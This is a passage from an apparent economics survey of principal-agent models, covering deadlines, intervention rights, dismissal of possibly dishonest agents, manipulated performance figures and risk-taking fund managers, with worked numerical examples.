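| 0.6 | 3.11 | 2.71 | 3.11 |
| 0.7 | 3.56 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 0.8 | 4.09 | 3.69 | 3.20 |

Agents with an initial belief below 0.62 stop when they like, which is later than the principal wants. The deadline stops the rest, and it stops the most optimistic too early. The principal gives up some of the best projects to limit the effect of the agent's bias. In the paid contracts, by contrast, she set an early deadline to limit his rent.

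A success that proves the project is good removes the deadline, while each success that is only encouraging extends it. Guo gives the example of Google Wave, a well-funded product that Google cancelled in August 2010 because it had missed the goal set by Google's executives.

The principal is tempted to break most of the promises in the earlier models, but not this one. By 3.20 years, the more pessimistic agents have stopped on their own. Those still working had initial beliefs between 0.62 and 0.80, with an average of 0.71. After 3.20 years without a success, an initial belief of 0.71 has fallen to 0.091, which is exactly where the principal wants to stop. She can't make an exception for the most optimistic agents, because everyone still working would claim to be one of them. Before the deadline, she is optimistic enough about the remaining agents to let them continue.

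This depends on the direction of the agent's bias. According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, Guo also considers an agent who wants to act too early, and finds that in this case the principal would later want to change the contract. The agent in Escobar and Zhang's model has the same bias, and the principal is likewise tempted to break her promise.

The rule would fail if the agent could fake successes. Even a pessimistic agent could fake one success just before the deadline, which would remove the deadline and let him continue for as long as he liked.

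### When a right to intervene helps

Instead of setting a deadline, the principal can let the agent investigate and keep the right to take over. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025), in *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, show that keeping this right can leave her worse off even when she sees everything he finds, because it changes what he chooses to investigate.

Suppose an expert has to approve or reject a product that may be good or bad. He can search for proof that it is good or for proof that it is bad, and the only drawback of either search is delay. The principal sees which search he chooses and what he finds, so he cannot misreport either. Both want the right decision, but the expert is also biased toward approval and the principal toward rejection.

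Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova focus on cases where the expert does best to look for evidence against the more likely answer. An optimistic expert searches for proof that the product is bad, and becomes more optimistic when he finds none. Likewise, a pessimistic expert becomes more pessimistic when he searches for proof that the product is good and finds none. In both cases, he decides once he is confident enough.

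Suppose each party gains 10 from a right decision and loses 10 from a wrong one. The preferred decision is worth an extra 1, whether or not it is right. Searching for the right kind of proof finds it at a rate of 0.25 a year, and both parties discount at 25%. If the expert decides alone, he searches for proof that the product is good whenever his belief that it is good is below 0.47, and he rejects the product if that belief falls to 0.24. The principal would reject it at 0.28, so she gains by taking over at that point.

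But the expert knows that she will take over, which makes the search for proof of a good product less attractive to him. At a belief of 0.45, he therefore looks for proof that it is bad instead. If he finds none, the belief rises, away from the point where she would reject the product. At that belief, she would rather have him search for proof that it is good, so the right to intervene makes her worse off:

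| Extra value of the preferred decision | Initial belief that the product is good | Principal's payoff if the expert decides | Principal's payoff if she can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 5.27 | 5.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.66 | 3.59 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 6.65 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 3.79 | at least 4.00 |

When the expert gets an extra 3 from his preferred decision, he searches for proof of a bad product at a belief of 0.45, even if the principal can't intervene. She would rather reject the product immediately, for an expected payoff of 4.00, than wait for him. Her right to intervene no longer leads him to choose a worse search, and she benefits from having it.

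In the example, the right to intervene never hurts and sometimes helps when the extra value is above about 2.4, but below that it helps at some beliefs and hurts at others. This threshold is lower if the parties are less patient. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova prove the result only for discount rates at least as high as the rate at which proof arrives, which means that learning is slow relative to how quickly the parties discount the future.

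The right to intervene helps the principal only when the expert searches for too long, because she can stop him but can't make him continue. For example, when the extra value is 1, he approves the product at a belief of 0.72, but she would want him to keep looking for proof that it is bad until 0.76. If he had to pay for the search himself, he would also stop a fruitless search for proof of a good product sooner, so she would have less reason to intervene.

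Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova compare the arrangement to a referendum, which lets voters take a decision away from the government. The principal takes over only when she has seen enough evidence to decide, not because she suspects the agent of dishonesty.

A related model by Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, which Hörner and Skrzypacz describe in their survey, leaves the decision with the principal from the start. A regulator can recall a product, while its manufacturer wants to keep it on the market for longer. The manufacturer chooses what further information to collect but has to disclose whatever it learns. If their interests are close, the manufacturer puts off the investigation and eventually reveals everything. The regulator waits for this information, sometimes past the point when she would otherwise have recalled the product. If their interests are far apart, the manufacturer reveals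 only enough to prevent a recall, and the regulator does no better than she would with no further information.

### Limits on what the agent may choose

The principal can also let the agent decide but forbid some options. An agent who can always choose a safe option may not bother to learn which of the riskier ones is right. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that it can be best to forbid the safe option, even if that option initially looks better than the others, because the agent then has to find out more.

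This doesn't work in *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), where no option is safe in this sense. Forbidding the option that looks best at first would make the agent learn more, but it would also prevent him from choosing that option when it turned out to be right. The principal therefore gains nothing by restricting his choices, although she may gain by choosing an agent whose initial belief differs from her own.

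The principal can also restrict the investigation instead of the decision. *Delegating Experiments* (Wittbrodt and Yoder, 2025) studies an agent who wants a project approved and already has some private information about it. The principal can't pay him or promise approval, but she can decide which experiments he may run. The paper shows that she can learn some of what he knows from the one he picks. For example, a drug regulator could offer companies a set of acceptable trial designs.

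The best restrictions usually depend on how often the principal expects each situation to arise. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who can't estimate this and wants to limit her worst possible loss compared with what she would get if she knew everything. She does best to choose the agent's permitted actions at random. The agent can keep to a default or choose from a range of higher actions, with a gap between them. In a company, for example, the gap would keep a manager who likes large investments from slightly exceeding the default whenever it suited him.

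The models of who should decide make different assumptions about what the agent can misreport:

| Model | Can the agent make false reports? | When he should decide freely | When the principal should limit him or decide herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessein | Yes, about everything he knows | His bias is small compared with her uncertainty | She should decide alone if his bias is large |
| Escobar and Zhang | Yes, about everything he learns | After a long enough silence, if there is no deadline | She should delay the investment before then, or set a deadline if he is very keen |
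| Guo | Only about his initial belief | Before the deadline, and after a success that proves the project good | She should stop him at the deadline if he has had no success |
| Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova | No | Their interests are close, for some intermediate beliefs | She should keep the right to intervene if their interests are far apart |

In Dessein's model, handing over the decision prevents false reports only if the principal can't take it back. If an agent who always wants to invest 10 too much chooses 40, the principal can infer that the right size is 30. But if she could then reduce the investment to 30, he would expect this and choose a larger figure, so his choice would be no more credible than a report.

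## When to end the project or dismiss the agent

A principal who is unhappy with an investigation should end the project if she doubts the hypothesis and dismiss the agent if she doubts him. These are separate decisions, and the same event can reduce one doubt while increasing the other.

### Two beliefs that move in opposite directions

In the running example, the probability that the hypothesis is true starts at 0.6. If it is true, honest work produces breakthroughs at a rate of one a year. Suppose the agent is honest with probability 0.8. If he is dishonest, he does no research and always reports a fake breakthrough within the year.

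An honest agent has a breakthrough to report within the year with probability 0.6·(1 − e^(−1)) = 0.38. The principal therefore receives a report with probability 0.8·0.38 + 0.2 = 0.50, and Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| | Hypothesis is true | Agent is honest |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| After a silent year | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| After a reported breakthrough | 0.84 | 0.60 |

If the agent hasn't reported a breakthrough, the hypothesis is less likely to be true. The lack of a report also suggests the agent is honest, because a dishonest one would have reported something by now. A reported breakthrough supports the hypothesis, since it proves the hypothesis if the agent is honest and is uninformative about it if he isn't. But it also makes the agent seem less honest, because dishonest agents report breakthroughs more often than honest ones.

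If a new agent would also be honest with probability 0.8, the principal should act on the reported breakthrough but give her next project to someone else. If the agent reports no breakthrough for a year, she should keep him, even if she soon moves him to a different project. If she instead dismissed agents for lack of results, everyone she dismissed in this example would be honest.

An implausible discovery damages the agent's reputation more. If the hypothesis had started with a probability of 0.2, a reported discovery would raise that probability to 0.47 and lower the probability that the agent is honest to 0.34.

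The agents in this example don't react to the principal's rule, but real agents would. Honest agents would hide a breakthrough if reporting it got them fired, and would look for something to report if they were fired for staying silent.

### When the threat of dismissal backfires

*Our distrust is very expensive* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2019) shows how far this second reaction can go. One of its examples is a scientist at a drug company. A good scientist sometimes has a strong idea for a drug trial, which always succeeds, and sometimes a weak one, which may fail. A bad scientist has no ideas, and any trial he runs fails. Trials cost the scientist nothing, and he only wants to keep his job.

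The principal sees whether the scientist runs a trial and whether it succeeds, but not how good the idea was. She decides each period whether to keep him and can't commit in advance. He can pretend to have an idea worth testing, but in this model he can't fake a success.

Suppose a good scientist has a strong idea in 20% of periods and a weak one in 40%, and that weak ideas succeed 20% of the time. A success is worth 1 to the principal, a failed trial loses her 2, and employing him costs 0.05 a period. She values a payoff next period at 0.9 times the same payoff now. Testing a weak idea loses her 1.4 on average, so she wants him to test only strong ones. If she knew he was good, he would not need to prove himself and could test only strong ideas, which would make him worth (0.2 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5 to her.

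If she isn't sure, a run of periods without success will eventually bring him to a last chance, when she will dismiss him unless he succeeds immediately. A good scientist who has only a weak idea will then test it, because a 20% chance of keeping his job is better than none. Let p be the probability that he is good. Even if she keeps him forever after a success, employing him for this last period is worth at most

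p·[0.28·(1 + 0.9·1.5) − 0.32·2] − 0.05 = 0.018·p − 0.05.

This is negative for every p, so she won't give him the last chance. The period before it then becomes the last chance, and the same reasoning applies there. So she never hires him if she has any doubt that he is good, even if she is 99.9% sure. Her payoff is then zero, compared with 1.5 if she were certain.

If her loss from a failed trial were 1.8 instead of 2, she would hire a scientist whose probability of being good was above 0.61, and put up with some weak trials.

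Reasoning backward from the last chance requires more care than this sketch suggests, because a patient principal might accept losses for a while and learn so slowly that no last chance ever arrived. Deb and colleagues rule this out by showing that successes would then become too rare to cover the cost of employing the agent.

Bonuses don't solve the problem. A bonus for success gives the scientist another reason to gamble on weak ideas. A payment after a failure might restrain him, but at the last chance the principal would have no reason to pay someone she was about to dismiss. Manso's payment for early failure requires the commitment she lacks. Limited liability also prevents her from making the scientist pay for failed trials.

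### Dismissing agents who have proved themselves

The breakdown depends on the seemingly harmless assumption that the principal will not drop a scientist with certainty as soon as he proves he is good. The published version, *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022), shows that both sides can gain if she sometimes does.

The simplest arrangement is a fixed term. If the scientist is good with probability 0.8 at the start, the principal can employ him for twelve periods and then let him go, whatever he has achieved. Since his results don't affect his job, a good scientist has no reason to test weak ideas. Even after eleven periods without a success, he is good with probability 0.256, just above the 0.25 at which his expected successes cover the cost of employing him. The principal doesn't need to promise to stop after twelve periods, because if both expect him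 to do nothing after that, she has no reason to keep him and he has no reason to work.

Another arrangement gives the scientist two chances and a notice period:

- In the first period, a success earns him a permanent job and a failure costs him his job. If he runs no trial, he gets a second period. A good scientist therefore waits for a strong idea, because his chance of success in the second period is 28%, compared with 20% for a weak idea now.
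- In the second period, he tests weak ideas too, and a success still earns him a permanent job.
- If he has not succeeded by then, he works for a third period and leaves, even if he succeeds in it.

The third period is profitable for the principal because the scientist has nothing left to gain from weak ideas. That profit makes the principal willing to risk the second period. Deb and colleagues compare the third period to the extra year that universities usually give professors after denying them tenure.

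The 2019 version proposes a longer contract instead. If the principal commits to ten periods at once, and afterwards keeps only a scientist with at least one success and no failures, a good scientist tests only strong ideas until the tenth period. In the example, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Decides each period and keeps scientists who have proved themselves | 0 |
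| Two chances and a notice period | 0.35 |
| Fixed term of twelve periods | 0.79 |
| Ten-period contract, then a permanent job after success without failure | 1.07 |
| Knows from the start who is good | 1.20 |

The fixed term does better than the notice period here, but it would do worse if the principal were much more patient, because the principal must let every good scientist go after twelve periods.

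Deb and colleagues apply the same idea to term limits for politicians. In the model, term limits work because they remove good politicians along with bad ones, which is also a common objection to term limits. A politician who can't stay has no need to prove himself with risky policies.

The 2019 version of the paper calls such endings unrealistic, because two people who both know they would gain from continuing could agree to continue. The published version instead presents these endings as the remedy. The temptation to continue would probably undo an unwritten understanding between a company and its best scientist, though probably not a term limit in a constitution. The ten-period contract therefore looks safer, if the company can sign one.

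The breakdown also requires that ideas go stale. If a scientist could store his ideas, the principal could ask him to wait before running any trial, and he would then be more likely to have a strong idea.

### Strong performance just before the end

A drug trial shows whether the drug worked, but many agents can improve the figures by which others judge them. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies an investor who watches a noisy measure of a start-up's performance, such as its sales growth. A good founder's company performs well on average without special effort. A bad founder can reach the same average by spending money to boost the figures, for example on promotions.

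The investor sees the figures but not whether the founder has boosted them, and she values them only as evidence about the founder. She can withdraw only when an opportunity arises, such as a board meeting, and she can't commit to continuing. In equilibrium, she withdraws at the first opportunity when her suspicion, the probability she assigns to the founder being bad, is above a threshold.

In the paper's numerical example, withdrawing from a bad founder gains her 1 and withdrawing from a good one costs her 1. Opportunities arise twice a year on average, both sides discount at 50% a year, and boosting costs a bad founder half of what he gets from the funding. If she expected no further information, she would withdraw at a suspicion above 0.5. Because she can still learn something, she waits until it reaches about 0.565. Solving the model's equations for these values gives:

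| Investor's suspicion | How intensively a bad founder boosts | Expected performance, relative to a good founder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 90% |
| 0.35 | 31% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 64% | 82% |
| 0.565 (threshold) | 83% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 35% | 61% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 35% |

A bad founder doesn't boost his figures while the investor trusts him, because his funding is safe. He also gives up boosting them once her suspicion is far above the threshold for withdrawing the funding. He boosts them most when she is about to withdraw, because a small change in her belief can then decide whether he keeps the funding. Expected performance therefore rises as her suspicion approaches the threshold, even though the founder is increasingly likely to be bad.

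The investor expects bad founders to boost their figures, so her suspicion falls only when the figures exceed what she expects. At the threshold, she already expects 91% of a good founder's performance. She also learns very slowly there, because good and bad founders' figures look almost the same. The variance of changes in her belief is less than 3% of what it would be if bad founders never boosted their figures.

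Ekmekci and colleagues mention Luckin Coffee, which reported selling 470% more items in the third quarter of 2019 than a year earlier. Its share price fell by 75% in April 2020 after it admitted to fabricating sales data. Cases like this fit the prediction, but they are famous failures chosen with hindsight. A proper test would also count the companies that performed just as well and turned out to be sound.

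### Why more precise figures can hurt the principal

The investor might respond by asking for more precise figures. These would expose a bad founder quickly, so he has a stronger reason to boost them. If bad founders didn't react, more precise figures would always help the investor.

Ekmekci and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how easily she can withdraw. In the example, suppose her suspicion starts at 0.5. Figures that are pure noise are worth nothing to her, while knowing the truth immediately would be worth 0.40. With moderately noisy figures, her payoff is between the two. But as the figures become almost perfectly precise, her payoff falls back to zero, because a bad founder then boosts them so intensively near the threshold that she never learns anything that would change her decision.

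If she could withdraw less than once every two years on average, the effect would reverse. A bad founder would then prefer to let her find him out, because he could keep the funding for a long time before she could act. With 0.4 opportunities a year to withdraw, almost perfectly precise figures would be worth 0.22 to her. An investor who gets very precise figures can therefore gain from being slow to act, because the delay works like a promise not to withdraw too soon.

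At the threshold of 0.565, where she needs the figures most, even moderately noisy ones don't help her much. They give her an expected payoff of 0.13, compared with 0.10 without any figures and 0.45 if she knew the truth.

If only the investor is very patient, she can wait until she is almost certain. If both are very patient, the bad founder's wish to keep his reputation has the stronger effect, and in the limit she learns nothing useful. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that she may then need a deadline or grace period she can commit to, or large fines for manipulation.

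### Results that look too good

In *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022), the agent can't raise his average performance, but he can take more risk. The principal sees a single result, such as a fund manager's return, and decides whether to keep the agent. She doesn't see how much risk he took and can't commit to a rule in advance.

Suppose good managers score 60 on average and bad ones 40. Each manager chooses a standard deviation of at least 10 for his score. Half the managers are good, and the principal keeps any manager who is more likely to be good than bad.

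If everyone chose the minimum risk, she would keep managers who scored above 50. A bad manager would then want more risk, since he needs luck to pass, while a good one would want as little as possible. But once bad managers take more risk, very high scores come mostly from them, so the principal has to add an upper limit. In equilibrium, bad managers choose a standard deviation of about 22, and she keeps those who score between 47 and 83:

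| Score | Probability that the manager is good | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23% | Dismiss |
| 50 | 60% | Keep |
| 65 | 79% | Keep |
| 80 | 60% | Keep |
| 90 | 23% | Dismiss |

A bad manager knows about the upper limit but takes the risk anyway. He passes 35% of the time, compared with 24% if he took the minimum risk under the same rule.

The principal dismisses about 11% of good managers, nearly all for low scores. The upper limit of 83 leads it to dismiss only 1% of good managers, and 72% of the managers who score above that limit are bad.

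A simple pass mark is sometimes still right. If the principal could see how much risk each manager took, bad managers would have to copy the good ones, and a higher score would always be stronger evidence that a manager is good. A pass mark is also right if she already thinks well of the manager and luck matters a lot. Espinosa and Ray show that if he is good with probability 0.75 and she needs a probability of only 0.5 to keep him, the upper limit disappears once the minimum standard deviation exceeds about two thirds of the gap between good and bad managers' average scores. But if managers can serve at most two terms and she can always hire a new one from the same pool, the upper limit always remains.

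The evidence is mixed. Espinosa and Ray quote the chief executive of Skandia Fund Management, who told another economist that the firm gradually drops managers whose returns are too high or too low compared with an index. But investors as a whole tend to move money to funds that have done well. This may be because luck matters so much in fund management that a simple pass mark is the right rule there.

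The upper limit catches agents who gamble, but the model assumes that a manager can't alter his score once he has it. An agent who could invent a result would report 65, the score that makes him look best, and the limit would not catch him. A principal who worries about fabrication should therefore not be reassured by a moderate result.

Espinosa and Ray report from a companion paper that the principal in this model would do no better if she could commit to her rule in advance.

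### The cost of dismissing an honest agent

Suppose the principal gains G by dismissing a dishonest agent and loses L by dismissing an honest one. If she can't learn more, she should dismiss the agent when the probability that he is dishonest is above L/(G + L). This threshold is 0.5 if G and L are equal and 0.75 if L is three times G. If she can learn more by waiting, the threshold is higher, as it is for the investor.

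Even a sensible threshold leads to many mistakes. An investor who withdraws at a suspicion of 0.565 abandons a good founder 43.5% of the time. In the example with two beliefs, an agent who reports a breakthrough is dishonest with probability 0.40. If the principal dismissed every agent who reported one, 60% of those dismissed would be honest agents who had just made a real discovery.

An inspection that always exposes a fake would avoid these mistakes. It is worth 0.4·G to her if she would otherwise keep the agent, and 0.6·L if she would otherwise dismiss him. With G = 20 and L = 10, she would dismiss him if she could not inspect, so she should be willing to pay up to 6 for an inspection.

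Wrongful dismissals also weaken the threat of dismissal. In the example of Lukyanov's inspection model, the principal had to inspect 28% of the time to deter a deception worth 5 to an agent who valued the relationship at 20. Suppose the agent gets 2 per period and values each period at 0.9 times the one before, which gives the 20, and that an honest agent has a 10% chance of being wrongly dismissed each period. The relationship is then worth only 2/(1 − 0.9·0.9) = 10.5 to him. Since honesty gives him only a 90% chance of keeping it, the principal would have to inspect 5/(0.9·0.9·10.5) = 59% of the time to deter the same deception.
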